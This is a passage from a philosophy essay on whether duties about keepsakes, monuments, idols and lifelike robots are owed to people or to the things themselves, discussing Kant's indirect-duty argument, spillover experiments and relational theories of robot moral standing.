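Matthes argues that things we value for their history need not be irreplaceable. A collector who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played may not mind which one he gets. If a family values several heirlooms only because they belonged to a great-grandmother, one of them may do as well as another. A thing can also be irreplaceable without having historical value. If only one umbrella remained in the world and nobody could make more, it would be irreplaceable but still just a tool for keeping off the rain. Matthes thinks that historical objects are special because they connect us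 with the past. The desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence, for example, survives from the eighteenth century, which we cannot visit.

The umbrella example also shows that a thing can be irreplaceable even though we can't wrong it. Someone who breaks the last umbrella in the world may wrong the people who get wet without it, but doesn't wrong the umbrella. We can also wrong something that is replaceable. A farmer who tortures one of his ten thousand hens wrongs that hen, even if he could replace her the next day.

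In 1944 Harold Nicolson, an English writer and politician, wrote that he would save St Mark's in Venice even if it meant the death of his sons, because the irreplaceable is more important than the replaceable. Matthes can't decide which is more distasteful, weighing the sons against a church or implying that human lives are replaceable. Nicolson presumably meant that there would always be other people. That is true, but his sons could still reasonably complain that he had sacrificed them. If he had saved them and lost St Mark's, we might be very sorry about the loss, but the church would have no complaint against him.

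In another example that supports this conclusion, Matthes imagines a world in which objects divide like cells, so that your grandfather's ring could become two rings with the same past. Either could now replace the other, though you would still value both for their history. You could give one to your sister, and you would probably worry less about losing the one you kept. By contrast, when an embryo splits into twins, the parents have two children to look after, and neither child matters less because of the other. A spare makes a ring more expendable because the ring's purpose is to keep a family in touch with someone they loved, and either ring can do that.

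Most duties about keepsakes are therefore easy to trace to people. A thief who took the eraser would have wronged Cohen. Matthes borrows Elizabeth Anderson's example of Sharon, who keeps an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to her. If Sharon threw it away in front of the friend, she would owe the friend an apology. We can imagine someone clearing Cohen's desk after his death in 2009 and finding a worn lump of rubber. If she has no idea what it is, she does nothing wrong by throwing it away. If she has read his essay, she might hesitate, but she would be thinking of Cohen rather than the eraser.

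### The Buddhas of Bamiyan

A monument can outlast everyone who built it or first cared about it. When the Taliban blew up the Buddhas of Bamiyan in March 2001, the two statues had stood in their cliff for about fourteen centuries, and the valley had been Muslim for most of that time. The people who lived there, mostly from the Hazara minority, no longer worshipped the statues but told a story in which the two were lovers.

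The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, had ordered his men to destroy the Buddha statues as idols. A Taliban envoy also explained the destruction as a response to foreigners offering money to protect the statues while Afghans were facing starvation. That was a poor reason to destroy them, since feeding children didn't require it. But the complaint has some force, because a starving child has a claim on us that a statue doesn't seem to have.

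Many people could complain about the Taliban blowing up the statues. The Hazaras, whom the Taliban had persecuted for years, lost the most famous thing in their valley. Buddhists elsewhere saw armed men treat a sacred image with contempt. Millions of others lost the chance to see the statues, and the monks and sculptors who made them probably hoped that they would last. If we set these people aside, as in the case of the last woman on Earth, it may still seem a pity that the statues are gone. That could be a reason to believe in an undirected duty to preserve such things, but it doesn't show that the statues themselves were wronged.

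### Whom did Al Mahdi wrong?

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which did not exist in 2001, later tried a man for a similar act. In the summer of 2012, armed Islamist groups controlled Timbuktu in Mali. Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi, who ran their morality police, organised an attack on nine mausoleums of Muslim saints and the door of a mosque. He pleaded guilty, and the judges sentenced him to nine years in prison for the war crime of attacking protected buildings. The ICC (2016) called the crime grave but added that crimes against property are generally less grave than crimes against persons.

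The judges then had to decide who was entitled to redress. In the ICC's *Reparations Order* (2017), they named the faithful and inhabitants of Timbuktu as direct victims and held that the attack had also affected people throughout Mali and the international community. Applications came from 137 individuals and two organisations. The judges set Al Mahdi's liability at 2.7 million euros, although he had no money, and asked the court's trust fund for victims to help pay.

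| Harm | Al Mahdi's liability | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the buildings | €97,000 | the community of Timbuktu |
| Lost income | €2.12 million | people who lived entirely off the buildings, such as their guardians, and the wider community |
| Mental suffering and disruption of culture | €483,000 | descendants of the people buried there, and the wider community |

Mali also received one symbolic euro. Another went to the international community, with the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, as its representative.

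The damage to the buildings accounts for less than four per cent of the total, and even that part is for the community that the judges said the buildings belonged to. UNESCO had already rebuilt or restored them by then. The defence argued that this should count in Al Mahdi's favour, but the judges disagreed, because later repairs did not reduce the harm he had done. They added that rebuilding can never fully make up for the loss of a historic building, since some of the authentic material is gone.

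The lawyer for the victims had asked for reparations for each building "to repair the spiritual harm". The applicants wrote about their own suffering, though the phrase alone could suggest that the buildings had suffered. They had wept, lost their faith or felt humiliated, and many had believed that the saints protected the city. One wrote that when the mausoleums fell, "we were shattered as well". Al Mahdi apologised to his family, to Timbuktu, to Mali and to the international community. The judges considered the apology genuine and ordered court officials to publish it in the city's main languages.

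The judges thought the shrines mattered as more than a source of income or comfort. They wrote that such heritage matters "not only in itself, but also in relation to its human dimension", and saw no conflict between this and naming only people and organisations as victims. The ICC also quotes Lyndel Prott, a former director for the legal protection of cultural heritage, on why anyone should protect monuments when people are dying. She answered that the dying people ring up and ask for it. That is a good reply to the Taliban's envoy, and it appeals to what people want rather than to anything owed to the monuments themselves.

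The case is weaker evidence about morality than it may look. Under the ICC's rules, only human beings and organisations can be victims, so the judges could not have awarded anything to a mausoleum even if they had thought Al Mahdi had wronged it. They could not have awarded anything to the dead saints either, though someone who thinks we can wrong the dead might say that Al Mahdi wronged them by breaking open their tombs. The case does show that judges could take the destruction of irreplaceable buildings very seriously, and work out in detail what the culprit owed and to whom, without needing to treat a building as the victim.

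### A deity goes to court

Indian law has long allowed something close to what the ICC's rules exclude. In *Mullick v Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family took turns worshipping the household deity, and one of them wanted to move the image to his own house during his turn. The case reached the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British India. The judges held that a Hindu idol is a "juristic entity", which can sue and be sued, that its guardian may not treat it as a piece of furniture, and that its will about where it should stand deserved respect. They sent the case back so that someone with no stake in the family quarrel could represent the deity.

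This looks like a counterexample to Feinberg, who argued that nobody can represent a thing without interests because there is nothing to ask for on its behalf. The deity's representative would have had plenty to ask for, but he could learn what to ask for only from the founder's instructions, the customs of worship and the needs of the worshippers. A lawyer for a charitable trust works in much the same way, and nobody thinks the trust has feelings.

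The Supreme Court of India reasoned similarly in 2019, when it decided who owned a disputed holy site at Ayodhya. It held that legal personality belongs to the religious purpose that the idol embodies, not to the physical idol, so it survives even if someone destroys the idol. On this account, the law treats the stone as the visible part of an arrangement that people made for worship, not as a party that a vandal can injure.

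If a god is present in a stone image, as devotees may believe, then someone who smashes it insults the god, who may well have a will and be able to take offence. But people then have a duty to the god about how they treat the stone, rather than a duty to the stone. A person who doesn't believe in the god has no reason to think that the stone itself can take offence.

Legal standing is a poor guide to moral standing, because legislators and judges grant it for practical reasons. A shipping company can own property and sue its rivals, but if it goes bankrupt, we feel sorry for the sailors and creditors rather than for the company. In the American South before the Civil War, the law usually did not let enslaved people sue those who beat them, but their owners still wronged them. The judges in London could give the Mullicks' deity a representative without deciding whether it cared which house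 it stood in.

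## Can duties about unfeeling robots be owed to people?

Unlike a painting or an idol, a robot dog can be built to whimper when its owner kicks it. In February 2015 the American company Boston Dynamics released a video in which a man kicks Spot, a four-legged robot, hard to show how well it keeps its balance. Spot's legs scrabble until it recovers. Many viewers felt sorry for it, and some called the kick cruel.

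Some philosophers think robots might one day have feelings, but suppose we know that a certain robot dog has none. Its owner beats it every evening with a baseball bat, and it whimpers only because a program plays a recording. He isn't damaging anyone else's property. The most popular explanation of why he shouldn't do this is that it will make him treat people worse.

### The man and his dog

The explanation goes back to Kant's lectures on ethics, which discuss a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to work. Kant thought the man breaks no duty to the dog, though he may break a duty regarding it. The man damages the kindness in himself that he ought to show to people, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Kant told his students that the English kept butchers and surgeons off juries because such men had grown used to death.

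Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, explores whether the law should give robot companions limited protection, similar to the protection that animals get from laws against abuse. She argues that Kant's reasoning extends to robots, because people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane. Flattery (2023), in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets the argument out more carefully. With an extra premise about who is owed the duty, it runs as follows:

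1. If people regularly mistreat robots that look and behave as if they could feel, they become more likely to mistreat people.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to mistreat people.
3. They owe this to other people, or to themselves.
4. So they owe it to other people, or to themselves, not to mistreat such robots.

The first premise is empirical, and most of the dispute is about whether it is true.

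The second premise needs some qualification. Flattery points out that heavy drinking and stressful jobs such as police work may also make people treat others worse, but hardly anyone wants to ban them all. The risk to other people is a reason against doing something, but other reasons can outweigh it. The man with the bat has little reason for what he does except his own amusement.

Other cases of risk make the third premise plausible. A drunk driver owes it to the people on the road not to drive, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. Similarly, the man with the bat might owe it to his children and colleagues not to harden himself. If he lived alone on an island and would never meet anyone again, he could owe it only to himself. Even then, the argument would need the empirical premise that the beatings dull his sympathy.

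If the argument works, it protects robots more widely than property law does. You may smash the windows of your own car, but on this argument you should not beat your own robot dog.

### Four reasons to spare a robot

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh offers four arguments for giving robots "indirect moral standing". He means that people can have reasons to treat a robot well because of how they relate to it, whatever the robot is like in itself. A landlord's kitchen also has indirect standing, so this is not moral standing in Himma's sense. Coeckelbergh thinks any one of the four arguments is enough.

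One argument, a version of Kant's, is that we should not mistreat a robot if doing so would make other people think we are bad or likely to treat humans badly. This seems to match how people think. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) reports that 20 of 24 participants disapproved of being rude to a robot that was itself rude, mainly because of the effect on the speaker and on other people. But onlookers can be wrong about someone's character, and the argument does not apply to the man with the bat, because nobody is watching him.

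Coeckelbergh also argues from attachment and cooperation. If a patient finds a care robot comforting, we should not hit it, out of respect for the patient's feelings. If someone needs a robot for work or enjoys playing with it, damaging it harms that person, just as injuring a guide dog harms its blind owner. These duties are clearly owed to people, and they don't depend on robot abuse making anyone crueller. But they work like duties about keepsakes and tools, and they don't protect a robot that nobody needs or likes.

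The remaining argument, from Coeckelbergh, is that people who deal with a robot and seriously doubt whether it has moral standing should be cautious, because people have often been wrong about the standing of other humans and animals. He calls the robot's standing indirect because it rests on the human's doubt. Yet the reason for caution is that we might be wronging the robot itself. Someone who fires into a bush without checking for children acts badly even if the bush is empty, but he is supposed to check for the children's sake. If the robot dog feels nothing, as we are supposing, and its owner knows this, he has no such reason to be careful.

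### Reluctance to hurt a robot

Many studies show that people dislike hurting robots. Flattery cites two from 2007 in which people were more reluctant to strike or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion. In Darling's workshops, groups played for about 45 minutes with Pleos, which are robot baby dinosaurs. When she told them to destroy the Pleos, everyone refused, although they knew the toys felt nothing. Imperial College London's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes an online ball game in which people threw the ball to a virtual player that the others seemed to be leaving out.

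These studies concern only how people treat the machine, though people sometimes cite them in support of Kant's argument. Someone might hate smashing a robot dinosaur, smash it anyway, and be just as kind to his family the next day. Researchers can test the empirical premise only by looking at how people treat other people afterwards.

### Does it carry over to people?

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, report two studies with 1,261 participants in total. Participants worked on a creative task with a partner and then rated a stranger's work. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but the researchers told some participants it was an AI and others it was a person called Alex (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*). Those who thought they were working with an AI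 wrote to it more demandingly and later judged the stranger more harshly, even when they believed the stranger would never see the ratings.

The effect was small (d = 0.24, about a quarter of a standard deviation). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had worked with an "AI" would judge more harshly about 57 per cent of the time.

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments in which 4,171 people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer program. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The researchers told some participants they were playing a bot and others they were playing a human. Everyone then played ten rounds with a new, human partner.

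In the first experiment, people who thought they had played a bot had about half the odds of cooperating with the new partner (odds ratio 0.48). In the second, their odds were about a quarter lower (0.74). At these ratios, someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time would cooperate about 32 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. The second figure is more trustworthy because, in the first experiment, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't human either, which may explain part of the effect.

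The program's strategy also affected how people treated their next partner. People whose first partner always cheated gradually cooperated less with the next one. Those whose first partner copied their previous move cooperated more with the next, although in the second experiment this effect faded after about five rounds. The strategies had similar effects whether people thought they were playing a bot or a human.

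These experiments are good evidence that dealing with a machine can affect how people treat one another a few minutes later, but much weaker evidence that *mistreating* a machine does so. The researchers did not assign some people to abuse a machine and others to treat it well. Harrell and Traeger also adjusted their results for how each person had treated the first partner, so their figures show only what remains after accounting for that treatment. Playing a game against a program is also very different from beating a robot that whimpers.

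Che, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Spillover of Empathy*, have registered a trial of whether ten minutes with an empathetic chatbot makes people more helpful to strangers. It will test the effect of a machine's behaviour towards people, rather than their behaviour towards it. If the machine's behaviour matters more, the main duties may fall on the machines' designers.

Gu and colleagues worry about a slower change, which they call "norm leakage". People who spend hours giving curt orders to an obliging chatbot may come to expect the same compliance from other people. But most of the evidence covers only short-term effects. In one four-week study, heavier chatbot users reported socialising less with people, but the study had no comparison group without AI. And some users may practise patience with chatbots.

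Flattery knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans, and thinks research on animals may be the best guide. People who abuse animals are more likely to abuse people, but a lack of empathy could cause both. Flattery replies that abusing animals might still worsen that lack of empathy. Research on violent video games is also inconclusive. Some studies link the games to aggression, but none has established that the games cause violence.

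The empirical premise might well be true of a child who spends years kicking a robot puppy, but it is harder to believe of an adult who smashes one at a party. If the effects on other people are as small as the effects in these experiments, carry-over probably supports only a weak duty not to mistreat robots.

### Robots don't suffer

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, object that comparing robots to animals ignores the most important difference, which is that animals suffer and robots do not. That difference is a good reason to deny that we owe robots what we owe dogs. But as Flattery replies, Kant's argument for sparing the dog doesn't depend on its suffering. Kant thought that cruelty to dogs makes us worse to people because dogs behave so much like us when they are hurt, and a robot can behave that way too.

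The philosopher Paula Sweeney offers a better version of the objection. The owner of the robot dog believes that it can't feel pain, whereas a man who hits a real dog believes that it can. The owner may be getting into the habit of hitting only things he knows can't feel, which need not affect how he treats things that can. Flattery answers that our reactions don't depend on what we believe. People winced when the man kicked Spot, although they knew it was a machine, and the worry is that if we keep overriding such reactions, we will gradually lose them.

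The wincing shows that people have these reactions, but not that overriding them has this effect. Surgeons learn to cut into living people without flinching, and whatever Kant thought about juries, few of us fear surgeons outside work. Knowing why they are cutting may keep them from becoming callous, and knowing that the dog is a machine might do the same for its owner. But surgeons don't enjoy their patients' pain, whereas the man with the bat seems to enjoy the whimpering.

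### Cruelty without a victim

Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, thinks we can criticise this man without waiting for the experiments, because only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot. The man's enjoyment therefore shows a vice even if he never treats a person or an animal badly. Someone might doubt this, since plenty of gentle people enjoy shooting characters in video games. Sparrow's argument is more convincing if the man enjoys imagining a real dog in pain.

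Sparrow does not think that kindness to robots shows a corresponding virtue. He sees nothing to admire in someone who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for walks and gives it treats. He explains this with Aristotle's idea that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding what is good for people and how the world works. A wise person would know that a robot can't benefit from kindness, whereas cruelty requires no wisdom. Similarly, we condemn a bungled attempt at murder almost as much as a successful one, but give much less credit for an attempt to help that could never have worked.

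In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) disputes this asymmetry. He argues that vice also takes practical wisdom, because someone who wants to damage a robot has to know its weak points. But knowing them seems to be a skill rather than wisdom, just as being able to pick locks doesn't make a burglar wise.

Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition. They gave 146 American adults short stories about people treating robots well or badly and asked them to rate the characters' virtue from 1 to 10. Participants praised good treatment about as much as they condemned bad treatment. Characters averaged about 3.1 in the worst stories and about 7.9 in the best, equally far from the scale's midpoint.

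The statistical analysis is less persuasive than these averages. Wang and colleagues found that a cubic curve fitted the ratings best and took its symmetry as evidence against Sparrow. But every cubic curve is symmetrical about some point, which need not be the point where blame turns into praise. Answers to their three questions about whether an act was permissible were also not very consistent with one another. Still, the study casts doubt on Sparrow's impression that his intuition is widely shared. It doesn't show that he is wrong about virtue, since people may judge those who are nice to robots too generously.

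If Sparrow is right, we have a reason not to be cruel to robots but no reason to be kind to them, except perhaps as practice for being kind to people. The reason not to be cruel also needn't involve a duty to other people. A Kantian could say that the man with the bat owes it to himself to stop, and others might say that he violates a duty owed to no one.

Two of Sparrow's other examples show how we can owe duties about robots to particular people. In one, a man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He is polite to the white one, but swears at the black one and beats it. In the other, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow uses both to show that people judge how others treat robots, but Black people could also reasonably complain about the man with the butlers, and you could reasonably complain about what your former partner did. The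 robots stand for the people they resemble, much as parts of Cicero's body stood for Cicero when his killers put them on display.

These cases support duties to people about robots better than Kant's do, because they don't depend on whether the behaviour spreads. Your former partner wrongs you even if he treats everyone perfectly well afterwards, and even if you never find out. But they cover only robots that represent someone who can be wronged in this way. The robot dog isn't modelled on anyone's pet, and real dogs can't take offence at what happens to it.

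### Why build them at all?

If mistreating lifelike robots makes people dangerous to one another, the obvious remedy is to stop making such robots. Flattery accepts this and thinks that supporters of Kant's argument should too. They should want designers to make robots look and act as little like feeling creatures as possible, unless there is a good enough reason not to. A lifelike robot might be worth the risk if it could care for patients in ways that a plainer one could not. People who can see that a robot is a machine may still react to its cries, so exposing its circuits would not be enough.

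Some research suggests that protecting lifelike robots might not solve the problem. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes work led by Hye-young Kim, which found that people were more willing to mistreat humans when machines seemed more humanlike. According to PsyPost, the researchers ran five main experiments with robots and chatbots, the first with 195 people online. The proposed explanation, which Gu and colleagues report, is that when machines seem to have feelings and social skills, we see people and machines as more alike, and this makes real people seem less human. If this is right, a lifelike robot could make us treat people worse even if everybody treated it kindly, and a law against abusing it would not prevent that harm.

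This doesn't refute Kant's argument, which could still apply to how we treat the lifelike robots that already exist. But it makes the robot dog rather like a loaded gun in the house, which we have a duty to handle carefully but might do better not to have.

### Is the robot mistreated?

Several philosophers object that Kant's argument gives no moral claim to the robot we are supposed to protect, which John-Stewart Gordon calls a "great weakness". Flattery replies that this criticism is unfair because the argument starts from the assumption that robots have no moral standing.

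That is a fair defence of the argument, but it means that the argument cannot justify the pity many people felt for Spot. Their concern was for the robot itself, not for how the man who kicked it might treat people. Feinberg's animal lovers were right to think that cruelty laws protect the animals, because animals can suffer, but people who pity Spot are mistaken if it feels nothing.

Kant's argument does help explain why we mistakenly feel that someone has mistreated the robot. We react to whimpering and staggering before we think about what is causing them, and it is probably good for other people that we do. This explains the feeling without showing that it is correct, just as optics explains why a straight stick looks bent in water without showing that it is bent. The argument may still give us a reason not to ignore the feeling.

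If the argument were complete, our view of the man with the bat should depend entirely on the effects of what he does. Suppose researchers found that men who beat robot dogs for half an hour each evening were gentler with their families. The argument would then give these men a reason to continue. Many people would still find the beatings ugly, and Sparrow can explain why. But beating real dogs would wrong the dogs even if it had the same good effect, and it is hard to say how beating a robot would wrong the robot.

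The owner could also disconnect the speaker and take off the head and legs before he picks up the bat. Most people would then see a man breaking a machine and not mind much. Nobody thinks it would be all right to beat a real dog if he cut its vocal cords first.

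## Can relationships with people give a robot moral standing?

Kant's argument gives us reason to protect a robot dog only for the sake of people. Some philosophers of technology go further and hold that a robot can matter morally because of its relationships with people, even if it feels nothing. If they are right, we could owe a duty to a machine because of something outside it.

A group of soldiers became so attached to Boomer, a military robot, that they held a funeral for it and gave it two medals. Barrow (2022) notes in *Thinking unwise* that other robots of the same model would not have received this treatment. Boomer mattered to the soldiers because of what they had been through with it, much as Cohen's eraser mattered to him. But it is less clear that throwing Boomer in a skip would have wronged it.

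### Sentience and its critics

Most philosophers would start by asking what Boomer was like in itself. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set out the usual method, which Coeckelbergh calls the "properties approach":

1. Having a certain property is enough for moral standing.
2. This entity has the property.
3. So this entity has moral standing.

DeGrazia thinks the property is sentience, which he considers both necessary and sufficient for moral standing. He allows that a robot might be sentient without bodily sensations. He imagines a robot that has the job of getting a boy to school on time and is annoyed with itself when he is late. If it really cared, it could feel satisfaction and frustration, so it would have interests. It would then have moral standing even if the whole family hated it. Boomer presumably cared about nothing, so on this view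 it had no moral standing, however much the soldiers loved it.

Critics of the properties approach object that philosophers have never agreed on which property matters, and that nobody can observe another being's feelings directly. In *The Rights of Machines*, Gunkel cites Daniel Dennett's conclusion that we can't build a computer that feels pain because we can't settle what pain is. Gunkel adds that proving robots can suffer might require building one that does, which might itself be wrong.

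These are real problems, but they concern what we can know. Whether a patient is in pain matters even if the anaesthetist can't tell, and it would be odd to conclude that the patient's relationship with the staff matters instead. Still, DeGrazia rejects relational accounts without arguing against them in detail, so they deserve a closer look.

### Technologies as ends in themselves

Søraker (2007), in *The moral status of information and information technologies*, asks whether we should sometimes value a technology as an end in itself and not merely as a means. Drawing on Western and East Asian philosophy, he identifies two relational properties that might give a technology moral status, "constitutivity" and irreplaceability. Roughly, a thing is constitutive of a person if it is part of what makes her who she is.

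Suppose a woman with a failing memory has for years kept everything she needs to remember on an old tablet, including her grandchildren's names, recordings of her late husband's voice and directions home from the shops. It seems wrong to call the tablet just a tool, because she could not replace it and would hardly be herself without it.

But anyone who smashed the tablet would owe the apology to her, and she would not need the tablet's permission to wipe it. Søraker understands moral status as an obligation to take a thing's well-being into account, and it is hard to see what the tablet's well-being could be apart from hers. Constitutivity even seems to count against a duty owed to the tablet. Her right hand is also an irreplaceable part of her, and someone who injures it wrongs her, not the hand. The more closely a technology belongs to a person, the more natural it is to say that we owe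 the duty to the person.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, also appeal to irreplaceability, but within a network of social relationships. They would assess a social robot by how embedded it is in people's interactions, how much people depend on what it does, and how emotionally connected they are to it. Researchers could presumably estimate all three without knowing whether the robot feels anything, which is a practical advantage. The approach could also explain why a robot that has spent ten years in a care home should matter more than an identical one still in its box.

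However, the only bridge to a small island might do well on the same tests. The islanders meet on it, depend on it and may love it. If someone destroyed it, they would be angry on their own behalf, not the bridge's. Liu and Wang could answer that their standard applies only to social robots. They would then need to explain why a robot's social behaviour matters if the robot can't enjoy the company.

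### Standing that grows out of a practice

Coeckelbergh's four arguments in the previous section gave robots only indirect standing, but his social-relational account is more ambitious. It holds that moral standing grows out of social relations and is not found inside an entity. By the time we ask whether a robot has moral standing, our language, technology and way of life have already shaped how the robot appears to us. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh give the example of industrial farming, which defines animals as raw materials for food and clothing. A child who has named one of the calves sees that calf quite differently.

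Coeckelbergh has more recently argued that people help to create moral status by declaring it. In October 2017, Saudi Arabia declared Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face, a citizen. As Danaher recounts in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called this insulting, because the Saudi government did not recognise the full rights of many human beings, including women and migrant workers. Many people saw the declaration as a marketing stunt, and it would be strange to think that it gave them new duties to Sophia.

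Coeckelbergh can explain why the declaration failed. He thinks that only some statements about moral status make sense within a given community, and that once established there, a status becomes a social fact that individuals can't change at will. Similarly, a banknote has value because people generally accept it, whatever any one shopkeeper thinks.

Suppose a whole town accepts robots. Everybody greets them, nobody kicks them, and people say that kicking a robot wrongs it. The townspeople have a practice of treating robots well, but it is less clear that they owe the robots anything. Chess players must get their king out of check, and they talk about the king being in danger, but a player who cheats wrongs the opponent and not the king. A practice can include rules about a thing, and even talk of it as a victim, without making it something we can wrong.

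Coeckelbergh might reply that to be owed something is just to have the right place in a practice. The town's duties to its robots would then be as real as the townspeople's duties to each other. But their duties to each other would depend on local practice as much as their duties to robots do, which is much harder to accept.

A different objection, from the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, is that relationalism is a camouflaged version of the properties approach, because how we relate to things depends on what they are like. For example, people befriend robots that have eyes and voices more readily than objects that lack them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties. They think we first treat something as morally significant and then "find" in it the properties that seem to justify this.

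People do sometimes attribute qualities to a thing because of their relationship with it, as when the owner of an old car decides that it is stubborn. But a real dog yelps when a stranger kicks it, whether or not anyone has decided that it matters. Llorca Albareda rejects purely relational approaches and proposes two hybrids. If a hybrid only let relationships strengthen the moral standing of a being that already had some, as Warren thought they did for pets, it would not give the robot Boomer any.

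### Responding before we know

Gunkel starts from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that ethics comes before knowledge, so that when another person faces us, we have to respond before working out what they are. Levinas had human beings in mind, but Gunkel extends the idea to robots and, according to Barrow, thinks that anything might take on a face.

Gunkel cites an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues as evidence that people do respond to machines in this way. Each participant worked on a task with a robot and then had to switch it off and wipe its memory. The robot, whose programming was no more sophisticated than a basic chatbot's, begged them not to, and many hesitated. Its plea affected them even though they had no reason to think the robot would suffer.

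This is a fair description of the order of events, but we can still discover that our first response was a mistake. A father who hears crying at night gets out of bed without first considering whether babies are sentient. If he finds that the noise is coming from a television next door, he goes back to bed and does not think he has wronged the television.

Gunkel also writes that ethics is "about decision and not discovery", meaning that we decide together who belongs to the moral community. This is hard to combine with what he takes from Levinas. If a robot's face already makes a claim on me, then I discover that I owe it something, and I can't remove the claim by deciding otherwise. That would be a direct duty, and Gunkel comes closer to one here than Søraker or Coeckelbergh does. But we would need to know which faces make claims, and if anything can take on a face, a doll might have as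 good a claim as a robot.

If a robot's moral standing really depends on our decision, the robot has no claim on us until we decide. We might have excellent reasons to decide in its favour, but we would not owe it to robots to adopt a policy of treating them well. Gunkel does not recommend a particular decision about care robots. He thinks that treating them as mere tools may be harmful, and that giving them rights would force us to rethink much of what we believe about ourselves and about ethics.

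### Behaving like something that matters

Danaher agrees that we can't observe a robot's feelings, but he draws a different conclusion. He defends "ethical behaviourism", which says that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that has moral standing, we should give it the same standing. On his view, sentience may be what ultimately matters, but behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of it. He counts the observable workings of the brain as behaviour.

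Danaher asks us to imagine learning that a spouse of twenty years, who is as loving as ever, is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with silicon-based biology. He thinks it would be remarkably cruel to conclude that this person no longer matters, and he is surely right.

On this view, a robot that behaves like a dog has whatever claims a dog has, and we owe the corresponding duties directly to the robot. These duties don't rest on extrinsic value. The robot's behaviour towards us is our evidence that it has moral standing, and it could have the same standing even if everyone disliked it.

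The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects that we already know why robots act as if they had feelings, which is that somebody programmed them to. Danaher answers that a being's origins should not count against its moral standing. Parents may one day choose their children's genes, and those children will matter as much as any others.

Hauskeller's objection can also be about evidence. If a parrot has learned to say "My back hurts", we don't call the vet, because it would say this whether or not its back hurt. We know of nothing similar that would explain away a spouse's twenty years of affection. Danaher accepts that further investigation can undermine a performance, as when a friend who limped into your office yesterday is running down the street today. Opening up a robot dog and finding a motion sensor wired to a recording seems to be such an investigation. So an ethical behaviourist need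 not think that a man who hits his robot dog with a baseball bat wrongs it, although he might wrong a much more convincing one.

### The robot nobody likes

If standing comes from relationships, a robot everyone despises seems to have none. Few people would mind this, but the same reasoning could deny standing to a person everyone despises. Barrow argues that relational accounts lead to an extreme relativism in which no moral judgment is objectively true. Two people could then relate to the same robot differently, reach opposite conclusions about its standing, and both be right.

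A duty can depend on a relationship without being a matter of opinion. Jonker owes Stephanie help with her move only because he promised it, but everyone can agree that he owes it. Similarly, it could be objectively true that anyone who has lived with a robot for ten years owes it something.

The problem is more serious when standing depends on how a community treats a being. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh see their approach as strong partly because it exposes how powerful groups have excluded others from moral concern. But if people create standing by recognising one another, then slaves in a society that treats them as property have no standing for it to overlook. A defender can say that slaves were also parents, friends and neighbours, and that these relationships gave them standing whatever their owners thought. That helps, but a newborn baby abandoned on a hillside may have no such ties, and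 anyone who walks past still wrongs the baby.

Gunkel accepts the label of relativism but uses it in a milder sense, taken from the scholar Robert Scott, in which people have to establish their standards cooperatively and keep renewing them. In their joint chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also appeal to "ethical pluralism", the view that different cultures interpret and apply shared norms in their own ways.

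Barrow objects that Gunkel does not explain how a pluralist could show that one judgment about a robot is better than another. A principle for choosing between them would be the sort of fixed criterion Gunkel wanted to avoid. The objection seems right, and the same difficulty arises for the baby. A shared norm against abandoning babies protects this baby only if it covers babies whom nobody has yet recognised. Cooperation doesn't help either, because people who cooperate already recognise one another.

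Relational accounts based on history avoid this objection, because Boomer will always have served with those soldiers, just as a body will always have been Mary's. But a history of service with the soldiers would not give their boots a moral claim, so a defender of these accounts would have to explain why it gives Boomer one.

### Judge and jury

Gunkel criticises older theories for being centred on humans, because humans choose the test for moral standing, usually one they pass themselves, and then decide who else passes. Barrow replies that relational accounts have the same fault. Humans are still "judge and jury", because they decide whether to let the robot into the house and they assess the relationship.

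Barrow's objection applies in a weak form to every theory, because humans have to apply any theory they use, but it is worse for relational accounts. A human judge can rule in favour of a dog, and on DeGrazia's theory a judge who rules against the dog can be wrong, because the dog's pain doesn't depend on the ruling. If our responses help to create standing, it is much harder to say what the judge would be wrong about.

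Barrow also argues that we can't work out what to do from these accounts. Jibo was a small household robot whose makers advertised it as something between a thing and a member of the family. Suppose a visitor with no connection to the family or to Jibo knocks it off the table for fun. Barrow asks how anyone who thinks moral standing comes from relationships could justify condemning the visitor.

The natural answer is that the family loves Jibo. Delon's point that outsiders should respect close relationships would support this, but then the visitor owes the apology to the family. He would have wronged Jibo only if the family's affection gave Jibo a claim against people who don't share it. Barrow borrows a comparison with physical books from two philosophers who love them and think people should treat them with care. It doesn't follow that books have moral standing, and the philosophers don't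 think they do.

### Attachment by design

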